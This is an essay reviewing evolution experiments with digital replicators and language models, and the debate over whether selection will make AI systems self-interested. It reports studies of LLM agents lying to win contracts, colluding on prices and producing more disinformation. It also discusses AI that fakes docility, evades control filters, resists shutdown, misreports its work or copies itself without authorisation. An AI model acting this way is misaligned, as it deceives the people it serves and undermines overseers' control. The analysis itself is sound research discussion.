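| Tierra, time in proportion to length | Stayed near 80 for long periods, then jumped to between 400 and 800 |
| Tierra, time favours long programs | Usually levelled off in the upper hundreds, but passed 23,000 in one run |
| Avida, time in proportion to length, only EQU rewarded | Tended to be shorter than when all nine functions earned rewards |
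| Avida, time in proportion to length, all nine functions rewarded | Between 49 and 356 when EQU first appeared |

Programs therefore do not always shrink when only copying counts. The smallest program to evolve in Tierra had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger, but other Tierran programs grew without being rewarded for any task. Longer programs are not necessarily more capable, and growth can lead to extinction. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their dominant programs reached lengths of 700 to 1,400 instructions. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew, so they had probably crossed the error threshold.

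Extra length can also help a replicator copy itself. In another experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replicators shared one long memory, and the computer started running code at random points in it. Successful replicators had a long stretch of inactive code before a short working part, probably because starting in the middle of the working part usually caused an error.

Tierra's parasites and hyper-parasites fit the rule even though Ray did not reward any interaction between programs, because each program's environment included the others. A parasite did not have to copy 35 instructions, and a hyper-parasite gained a second processor, so both had an advantage. Much of the added complexity was in the relations between programs. The parasites, the social programs and the cheaters were all shorter than the ancestor, and the hyper-parasite was the same length. Parasites also helped to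 preserve variety. When Ray ran 20 sizes of host together without mutation, only the eight smallest survived, but adding one type of parasite allowed 15 to survive.

People had chosen what to reward in the experiments where replicators or controllers gained abilities that did more than help them exploit or resist their neighbours. Lenski and colleagues assigned a reward to each logic function, and Marstaller and colleagues picked a task that required memory. In this respect the experiments resemble breeder selection, although Avida's programs copied themselves. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features need useful intermediate steps. Their reply is a good defence of the claim that selection can build such features, but it leaves open how often an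 environment that nobody designed will reward the steps.

EQU can evolve under different sets of rewards. Lenski and colleagues also tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each of these environments, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%), compared with 46% when every function earned a reward.

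## Evolution experiments with language models

The self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida were short, often under 100 instructions. A language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, can do far more, but it normally has no access to its own weights, so it can't copy itself as those programs did. It can still leave descendants if something else copies its weights or instructions, or trains a new model on text it wrote. Two studies from autumn 2026 put language models under selection in these ways. In Hintze's study, tiny models produced the text used to train their successors. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), all the agents ran on one large model and inherited only their instructions.

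### Models that train their own offspring

Hintze's models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights. Each model emits a single text, which is its genome. An isolated environment called "the box" runs this text as a program, which builds a new model and trains it on the same text until the model has more or less memorised it. The box then samples a text from the new model one character at a time. Some characters come out wrong because memorisation is imperfect and sampling is partly random. These errors are the mutations, and the sampled text starts the next cycle.

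These models rely on the box roughly as a virus relies on a cell. The box supplies the computing power, training software and sampling, and applies the same rules to every genome. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genomes, so the experiment began with a designed replicator, as Tierra did.

In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring of the first genome were exact copies. The rest were sterile, since almost any random change to a computer program breaks it. To find out whether milder mutations are inherited, Hintze added text that the computer ignores. In one mutant, "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

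Hintze then tested selection on a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The population held 100 models, each with a computing budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations (40 TFLOP). Training the model used part of this budget, and each offspring text used 1 TFLOP of the rest. Hintze pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 at random. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

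Two mutations account for the improvement, and all 88 models that could reproduce in the last generation had inherited both:

| | Cost of training (TFLOP) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the model slightly larger. Training then took about a fifth more resources and the model could have three fewer offspring, but six times as many of them were exact copies. The larger size was an advantage here, even though the environment rewarded only copying, because it made copying more accurate. Hintze ran this experiment on one population, and only 7 to 12 of its 100 members could reproduce in generations 1 to 3. A second population might have died out before a helpful mutation appeared.

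### A sterile mutant

In an earlier population, Hintze drew each generation's parents in proportion to how fast they trained, without first checking whether their offspring worked. Eventually a mutation destroyed the settings that controlled training. The mutant barely trained, so it scored as extremely fast and was drawn as a parent 99 times out of 100 in generation 17. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

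Spiegelman's RNA also evolved under pressure for speed, but a molecule that the enzyme could not copy left no descendants. Hintze's first rule, by contrast, gave places in the next generation even to a model that could not reproduce. Under the fixed budget, the same mutant could have filled at most 40 places in a much larger pool. The extinction is therefore evidence about breeder selection using a score that was a poor substitute for fitness.

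### What selection kept and what drifted

Following populations for hundreds of generations took too many resources, so Hintze also followed three single lines of descent. At each step, one of the current model's offspring replaced it, even if all of them were worse.

In the first line, Hintze selected the offspring that copied most accurately with the least computation. The computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 TFLOP to 0.0026 TFLOP. The models also lost their attention layer, which relates each part of a text to the parts before it. Large language models depend on attention to use context, but a model that only reproduces one fixed text needs only a table of which character goes in which position.

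This genome also carried an abridged version of *Moxon's Master*, a story by Ambrose Bierce about a chess-playing automaton that kills its inventor. The models copied the story, but nothing depended on its content. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title, "answer" became "answe", and two deletions removed 40% of the text. The deletions were not entirely neutral, since a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy.

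The second lineage carried 100 questions with their answers, and the first model answered all 100 correctly. Hintze recorded the answers but did not select on them. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines of text contained errors, and the model got 84 questions right. One line had become "Sporo played at Wimbledon? tennis". No beneficial mutations appeared in this lineage.

The third line had a task, the falling-block game that Marstaller and colleagues had used. The genome carried a controller, a table of 64 letters, one for each combination of four sensor readings and two bits of memory. Each letter specified a movement and the next memory state. The best possible controller without memory handles 77.5% of cases correctly. The line started at 47.5%, passed 77.5% within 8 steps and was perfect at step 107. When Hintze held the memory in one state, the same table scored only 50%, so the solution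 depended on memory.

There are about 10⁶⁹ possible tables of this kind, and the line reached a perfect one after testing roughly 2,100 offspring. This demonstrates cumulative selection well, but language models contributed little to the result. The box read the table from the genome and scored it, so no language model played the game. The first genome also included a routine that concentrated mutations in the table, which let the table change without breaking the rest of the program. When Hintze ran the same search on the table alone, with an ordinary program making the mutations, the table improved about as fast. The perfect controller is also just a table of responses and does no planning.

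Even the replicating machinery deteriorated when nothing selected for it. At step 2 of the third line, a mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and it persisted because selection depended only on the game score. At step 97, the mutation routine damaged itself and could no longer write three of its twelve letters.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives a mathematical account of this kind of loss. Riis considers simple text generators that learn from a body of text and then replace some or all of it with their own output. If a word has frequency p and the generators write M new words, the chance that the new batch lacks the word is

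(1 − p)^M

A word that occurs once per 100,000 words has about a 30% chance of being absent from a batch of 120,000 words. On average, its frequency does not change from one generation to the next. But if each new batch replaces all the old text, a word that is absent from one batch cannot return, so rare words tend to disappear even without selection against them.

Riis also considers generators that look several words ahead and favour words whose continuations are likely to be accepted. If they publish whatever they generate, the text can settle only into states in which looking ahead no longer helps, because a generator that doesn't look ahead would produce the same text. If publication instead rewards correctness or another quality that short-range prediction cannot produce, the text keeps a deeper structure and looking ahead remains useful. This result is an unusually exact account of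 when selection maintains an ability to anticipate, but Riis proves it only for generators much simpler than modern language models.

### Populations that stopped mutating

Retraining a model in every generation is slow, so Hintze tried a version in which offspring inherited their parent's weights directly, with small random changes. The model used these weights to generate text containing both a controller for the falling-block game and the program that copied and altered the weights.

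Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Average performance at the game rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. The proportion of models that could still reproduce fell, and fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. Most mutations that had an effect damaged the copying program, because it took up more of the text than the controller did. Selection could not remove the damaged models fast enough. This resembles crossing the error threshold, but in a small population chance can also eliminate the few intact copies.

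Another 12 populations at the highest rate survived in a different way. In each, a mutation disabled the step that altered the weights, so every later child was identical to its parent. A model with this mutation has an immediate advantage because none of its offspring are broken. Its descendants can no longer improve at the game, but selection acts only on differences that already exist. When Hintze set the fitness of identical offspring to zero, all 80 populations in the new runs died out.

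A lineage of models that copies its own weights may therefore end its own evolution. Training each child on its parent's output does produce variation, but it is slow and loses much of the parent's ability. Hintze tried this for one generation with a small but real language model of 600 million weights. The child copied its genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that making 100 somewhat better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The experiments that ran for many generations therefore all used tiny models with narrow jobs, and it is uncertain how much of their results would carry over to large models.

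### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues avoided the expense of training by leaving the model unchanged. Their markets contained 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to answer the same question, such as "What is (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936)?"

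Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced. Sonnet 4.6 created the replacement's system prompt by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The instructions to Sonnet asked for variation but didn't mention what the market paid for.

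A third condition had no payments. In each round the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. They ran each condition ten times:

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

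Most of the original agents could not have lasted. To break even in the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time, and one that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units per round. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The average was still 160 in the last round, so the population was losing money and had probably not finished adapting.

Accuracy fell in the token market, which neither rewarded nor punished it, because accuracy is correlated with token use. Sonnet is more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps, and the steps use tokens. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the condition without selection, so it comes from the model and not from the markets. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because anyone who knows about this link could have predicted the collapse in accuracy. They suspect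 that such links will be harder to predict in other cases.

The change is visible in the inherited prompts. Late prompts from the accuracy market include "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". Those from the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection.

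The agents had no information about the market they were in, its payment rule or their own results, and no memory of earlier rounds. Neither an agent with the instruction "Silence is mandatory" nor the model that wrote the instruction was trying to save money. Some versions happened to be cheap, and those survived to be copied, just as Alchian's travellers kept going if they happened to be on the road with petrol.

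### How much of the change was selection

Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even when the researchers removed and copied agents at random. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests, but it is large enough to matter. If it is real, the rewriting itself tends to produce more careful instructions, and about half of the rise in the accuracy market might have happened without any market. That half would belong to the second term of the Price equation, not the covariance.

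*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes experiments in which one model rewrites a text, a second rewrites the result, and so on. Biases too small to notice in one rewriting can add up along the chain and pull the text towards a particular form. Sperber and others call a similar process among people cultural attraction.

The comparison with the random condition still supports selection on accuracy, since agents in the accuracy market ended at 94%, significantly above the random condition's 67%. Their higher token use could easily be due to chance or to the rewriting. The evidence from the token market is stronger, because accuracy and token use both fell there, whereas rewriting, if it had any effect, would have raised them.

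The accuracy market also went through very few generations. Bankruptcies made room for only about 19 new agents in a typical run, fewer than one for each of the original 20. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from selecting among the original prompts, since useful changes had little time to build on one another. The researchers had used a pilot study to adjust the population size, the number of rounds and the request for rewriting. They tested only one model on one kind of question.

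The choice of model is the main limitation for the question of whether selection builds planners. Sonnet 4.6 could already plan before the first round, and no change to its instructions could add or remove that ability. Selection could affect only how much the agents reasoned, which increased or decreased depending on the price. The researchers also did not try to measure the agents' goals. The prompts in the token market describe how to work, and an agent could have followed one with any motive or none.

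### Users who copy what pays

In an earlier experiment, the agents were told about selection. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a game in which players take turns giving away part of a resource, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gave up. The agents knew from their instructions that the best-performing half would survive to the next generation. New agents saw the survivors' strategies before devising their own. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over ten generations, while those running on GPT-4o became less so. The experiment had no condition without selection, so biases in how each model revises earlier strategies could explain the difference. Agents that know the rule might also cooperate, or stop cooperating, because they have worked out what will help them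 survive.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users do the copying instead. They asked three models to write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict, requesting selfish or opportunistic strategies in some cases and altruistic or collective ones in others. The models then turned each strategy into a short program. The 512 users started with various combinations of model and attitude, played in groups, and tended to copy the combinations of users who had done better.

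In the public goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it, and the group shares twice the total contributed. In a group of four, a contributor gets half a unit back from their own contribution, so contributing costs them half a unit. In a group of 64 they get back only about 0.03 and lose nearly the whole unit. The other two games involve contributing to prevent a disaster, which takes contributions from half the group, and harvesting a resource that regrows. These are the averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, where welfare runs from 0% for the worst total the group could get to 100% for the best:

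| | Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions took over in large groups even though users had only a mild bias towards copying those who were more successful. A user copied someone with the same payoff half the time, and this rose to only 73% when the other person's payoff was higher by the largest possible amount. Small groups preserved more of the collective instructions, probably because some happened to consist entirely of cooperators and did very well. Willis and colleagues found that the strength of the bias affected the exact results, but larger groups remained riskier.

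The researchers' requests included the word "selfish" from the start, so selection spread a trait that the requests had already introduced. It spread among users, who saw only which set-up a peer had and what payoff it earned. The strategies were fixed programs that could respond to earlier rounds but did no further reasoning during the game. The players were also anonymous and could not communicate, which ruled out reputation and agreements, two of the usual ways people sustain cooperation in large groups.

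### Agents that reason about winning

Training can also reward whatever output wins a competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, reasoning in writing before each one. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another model, chose between two versions of each message. They then trained the two models on the version that the majority preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In some runs, they also trained the models to predict what the audience would think.

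Harmful content became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, despite instructions to be truthful. The increases look larger as percentages of the starting rate than in absolute terms. In the most extreme case, disinformation in social media posts by the model Qwen rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. False claims in sales pitches by the other model, Llama, rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. People preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the improvement in its pitches was not just an artefact of the simulated audience.

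El and Zou conclude that competitive success came at the expense of honesty, but two of their results don't fit that conclusion well. With the simpler training method, false claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the trained model beat the untrained one only 50.08% of the time, so it made more false claims with almost no gain in success. Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. Falsehood and popularity are therefore correlated traits in most of these cases, but the link is less dependable than the one between tokens and accuracy in arithmetic.

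Agents can also change their behaviour by rewriting their own instructions, without training or a population. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 imaginary business situations. Each bidder had a private description of its true abilities, costs and schedule, while the client saw only what the bidders said. An auditor with access to the true information counted false claims. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

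In single-round bidding, with instructions that didn't mention deception, each of the six models made at least one false claim about its abilities in 84% to 94% of sessions. Each agent then reviewed a session and revised its instructions once. The models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the revision and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of statements that contained a false claim also rose for every model, from 64% to 78% in GPT-5's case.

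Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it had a single round of revision and no strategy left more copies than another. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from lying, because agents that the researchers steered towards honesty improved too. One of them, running on Gemini, won every contract. But these agents also made false claims. The auditor counted more than five per session for Gemini and Kimi under this guidance, compared with about 3.7 for agents revising freely. Better evidence that deception helps comes from nine new situations, in which agents steered towards deception won every contract when running on two of the models, while agents steered towards honesty won 67% when running on Qwen.

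Winning strategies can also be cooperative, at customers' expense. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) placed two selling agents in a market and had another model repeatedly improve their shared guidance. The agents came to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and the same guidance worked in markets that had not been used to develop it.

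The bidding agents' reflections suggest that much of their deception was deliberate. When the agents revised their instructions freely, Gemini's reflections contained a decision to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen's in 60%, and the agents identified all of their own false claims when asked. The bidders seem to have made false claims because they predicted the claims would help, which Pilgrim's agents could not do. But the researchers had given every bidder the goal of winning the contract, and each model could reason about that goal before the first bid.

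## Whether competition will make AI systems self-interested

Researchers told the bidding agents to win contracts, and the agents often lied to do so. Hendrycks expects competition to produce similar behaviour even when nobody sets such a goal, because AI systems that behave selfishly will spread faster than others.

### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems differ from one another, newer ones resemble older ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Natural selection therefore applies to them.
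2. Companies and armed forces compete so hard that selection may matter more than safety measures in deciding which systems survive.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that sometimes make altruism pay will not hold between AI systems and people.
4. The most influential AI systems are therefore likely to be selfish.

The first premise is easy to accept because Lewontin's conditions are minimal. Developers adapt older models, reuse their designs and training data, and imitate rivals' successes, and any of these practices passes features on to new models.

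The second premise concerns how much freedom developers have. People choose which systems to build, but Hendrycks thinks competition largely determines what they choose, so he sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also break the law when they expect to get away with it, so they will sometimes do better.

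Whether competition will make AI systems self-interested depends on how often lawbreaking goes undetected. If illegal shortcuts win an agent 10% more customers, but its developer withdraws it whenever somebody discovers them, the agent leaves 1.1(1 − c) times as many copies as a law-abiding one, where c is the chance of discovery. The lawbreaking agent spreads only if c is below about 9%.

To support the third premise, Hendrycks argues that the usual explanations of altruism may not extend to how AI systems treat people. Animals return favours, but an AI far more capable than people would gain little by trading with them. Animals also help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a group made up only of AI systems might outcompete one that also had to support humans. Moral reasoning would protect people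 only if it leads to moral truths, those truths favour humans, and AI systems act on them.

These points are reasonable for AI systems that no longer need people. At present, AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and money. Hendrycks lists four traits that could help an AI spread. The first is being useful to its user, and the others are seeming useful, preserving itself and seeking power.

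Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe an AI's behaviour and its effects, so an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. So does an AI that charms its users into objecting to its removal, or one that helps developers build systems that are harder to interpret.

Job losses are poor evidence that AI systems will deceive their overseers or try to hold on to power. If displacing workers is enough to make a technology selfish, then the power loom was selfish, since it spread at the expense of hand weavers and did them serious harm. Yet the loom did nothing to prevent people from switching it off.

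Hendrycks recognises part of this problem in an appendix, where he distinguishes selfishness from power-seeking and self-preservation. An agent that hoards resources may leave fewer descendants than one that shares them with its offspring, and an agent may sacrifice itself for others like it. His argument gives good reason to expect some AI systems to spread in ways that harm people. But it would support a prediction about their motives only if systems that wanted to spread did so more successfully than systems that wanted to do their jobs well.

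### Influence-seeking patterns

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an earlier argument that was directly about motives. He described training as a search through a huge number of ways of making decisions, which keeps those that score well. Once the search includes patterns that understand the world, it may find some that seek influence. These will also score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way for a system in training to gain influence.

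The coding agent's equally fit motives raised the same difficulty, which doesn't require competition between companies. A developer with no rivals could train an influence-seeking system by accident. Testing for bad behaviour might then remove the clumsy influence-seekers and leave those that behave well until they no longer have to.

Christiano did not know how often training would find influence-seeking patterns. He was concerned partly because many goals make influence useful, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But training does not draw goals at random, so the number of dangerous goals is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

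### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders have selected many breeds for obedience and low aggression, and owners often kill a dog that attacks people, so meeker dogs in those breeds leave more descendants.

Boudry and Friederich rely on a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. A population can be close to the clearest cases in some respects and far from them in others:

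| | Clear case of Darwinian evolution | Less Darwinian | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | No variation, as in most computer viruses | Exact, with most changes made on purpose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Large leaps | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from unrelated contemporaries, as in bacteria | Developers borrow from many systems |
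| Guidance | Nobody foresees the result | Intelligent agents design or choose variants | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on whether evolution is guided, especially in its selection step. Even if variants arise at random, somebody who chooses among them can favour traits that would never last in the wild. They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through the argument. Hendrycks, they argue, uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, but the conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection.

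On one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems fit the definition better, because companies decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous: breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

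The domestication argument is a good answer to the general claim that selection produces selfishness, but it leaves open what the selectors want and whether they can tell when they get it. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer under fierce competition because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

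People who compare AI to aviation concede that AI differs in two ways. It has so many uses that regulators will struggle to list everything that could go wrong, and engineers often can't explain how a model works. Breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes, but some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous. AI failures can also be harder to notice than plane crashes, because a customer may never learn that an AI misreported its work.

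An AI that understood how people were selecting it could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Their reply works if the selfishness is supposed to come from natural selection. But if training produced it by accident, as Christiano feared, selection for docile behaviour might fail to remove it. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as non-Darwinian.

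### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems may soon have components, learning rules and conditions of use that can evolve. They distinguish breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem selection, which arises in open environments. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that such systems could pass on improvements they had acquired or designed, instead of relying on useful mutations.

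Boudry answered in a short commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, and makes the case more fully in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes Müller and colleagues at length. Müller and colleagues regard Tierra as an example of ecosystem selection and argue that some recent methods are moving towards this kind of selection. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because the tests are standard coding benchmarks that people chose. That seems correct, although a language model now produces the mutations.

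Müller and colleagues also object that farmers select animals for traits such as milk, which do not affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. They argue that as AI systems become more intelligent, people lose the advantage that let them stay in control. Boudry replies that decades of selection for stronger chess programs have not made them any harder to control. This is only mildly reassuring, because a chess program can only choose moves, however good it becomes, while an agent that writes and runs software can affect the computers people use to supervise it.

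### Many selectors

Müller and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Domestication, by contrast, seems to imply a breeder with a plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, expects that once models with published weights are good enough to run autonomous agents, no company's platform will be able to control the agents, and their numbers will depend on the available computing power.

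Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders and no central plan. Since people want different things, many selectors should produce many kinds of AI and make a single selfish type less likely.

The largest set of evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models there. Many were fine-tuned, meaning that someone had trained an existing model further for a particular use. The researchers linked these models to their parents to make family trees, then compared the traits in each model's records and published description.

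Hugging Face models in the same family had more traits in common than unrelated models, so models do inherit traits. But siblings tended to resemble each other more than their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes 10 of them at random. A child then shares 90 traits with its parent but only about 81 with a sibling. If instead every child changes the same 10 in the same way, siblings share all 100 with each other but still only 90 with their parent. Developers must therefore often have made similar changes.

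Some of the changes had a clear direction. Multilingual models gave rise to English-only ones, and descriptions became shorter and more often came from templates. Restrictive commercial licences gave way to more open ones, often in violation of the parent model's terms. The change in licences supports Müller and colleagues because it shows that one developer's restrictions can disappear as others adapt the model.

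However, it does not show that models with open licences left more descendants. If child models tend to have more open licences than their parents, that change falls under the second term of the Price equation, not selection. The data on traits also came from records and descriptions, which would not reveal whether a tendency to deceive or resist control passes from one model to the next.

Boudry's point about variety holds where selectors want different things, but nearly all of them want low prices and successful results. Any trait correlated with a shared preference can spread in every market at once, even if nobody wants it, as wrong answers did in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

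### Selection for engagement

Müller and colleagues note that even if a company trains a model to be docile, the platforms that use it may favour versions that hold people's attention. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. But the harm would still come from people pursuing profit. In Boudry's view, calling the AI selfish adds nothing, just as it adds nothing to say that poodles' genes manipulate people who like fluffy dogs.

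This is a better guide to who is to blame than to which traits will spread. A poodle breeder selects directly for fluffiness, but a platform that promotes whichever chatbot gets the most minutes of use has chosen only a score, not the traits that raise it. Good jokes would raise the score, but so would flattery or sounding hurt when the user wants to leave, and the platform's managers might not know which was responsible.

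Selection for engagement is therefore between breeding and an ecosystem, because people set the criterion but nobody decides on the traits. It can easily produce self-interest in effect, since the chatbot gains use while its user loses time, even if the chatbot doesn't want anything. Hendrycks gives a similar example of an AI that begs people not to turn it off. Some people will protect it whether or not it is sentient.

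### Selection for evading controls

Antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI to have the same effect. Suppose a filter removes 99% of ordinary self-copying agents but only 90% of a rare variant. The variant is then ten times as likely to survive each round. If it starts as one agent in a thousand and the survivors multiply between rounds, it makes up about half the population after three rounds.

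Boudry accepts that competition will make AI systems self-interested if they go feral, meaning that they reproduce without human supervision, and thinks that some eventually will. In Boudry's view, the likely result is a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans did help to exterminate many large mammals, but Boudry notes that those animals had no comparably intelligent defenders.

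One of Boudry's readers adds that feral dogs still behave much more like pets than wolves do. The first feral AI systems might likewise keep much of the docility that people had bred into them. Selection could wear that docility away, but this would take time.

Breeding can also select for evasion if the breeder's tests are imperfect. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. Over 100 million tasks in normal use, the same system would fail about 100 times.

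Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always judged animals by their outward traits. This is true, but a capable AI, unlike a cow, might work out what the people selecting it are looking for and act accordingly.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems already deceive people. Müller and colleagues say they do, and that deception combined with the ability to act gives these systems leverage. Boudry thinks current models only imitate deceptive people in their training text. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives without knowing it, but whether the trick works affects how common its genes become. According to Boudry, nothing comparable happens to a language model after its release.

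Misleading people can affect what later models inherit. This happens if a company trains its next model on the answers that users rated highly and some of those answers are misleading. Boudry's own example of the moth requires only this kind of feedback, since the moth's genes have no more motive than the model does.

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They say this copying did not result from evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because so much is at stake, they want regulation before the risk is obvious. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but objects to a general rule of precaution, because it ignores the benefits people lose by delaying a technology.

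A third contribution suggests how to tell when a system has reached this point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would check each system for five properties:

- It can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something can vary them, such as rewriting or further training.
- Something selects among the variants, such as engagement, market performance or success at evasion.
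- It has access to outside resources, such as web browsers or rented computers.

This is more useful than asking whether AI as a whole is domesticated or feral. Someone could create a system with all five properties by publishing an agent with permission to rent computers and rewrite its own instructions, while ordinary chatbots remained under close control.

### When AI systems design their successors

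Harris models an arrangement in which people keep control of resources but AI systems design their own successors. Each program proposes new programs, with probabilities that depend on its code. People then decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. Since the number of programs that would fit on a one-terabyte disk has about 2.4 trillion digits, Harris assumes that no design occurs twice. The population therefore spreads through a branching tree of designs.

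What matters in the long run is how well a program's descendants do, which may have little to do with its own fitness. Let Z(s) be the total size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one copy. Harris defines the lineage exponent as

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation, where the limit exists. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is larger, by 3 to 2. After ten, B's is larger, by 1,024 to 3. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. In this model, selection favours being good at designing successors that people will want to fund, whether or not a program cares about having any.

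Selection does not necessarily raise mean fitness. If every program can design only one successor, slightly less fit than itself, there are no fitter variants to select, and mean fitness can fall to zero. Giving each program some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself helps, but mean fitness may still rise and fall forever.

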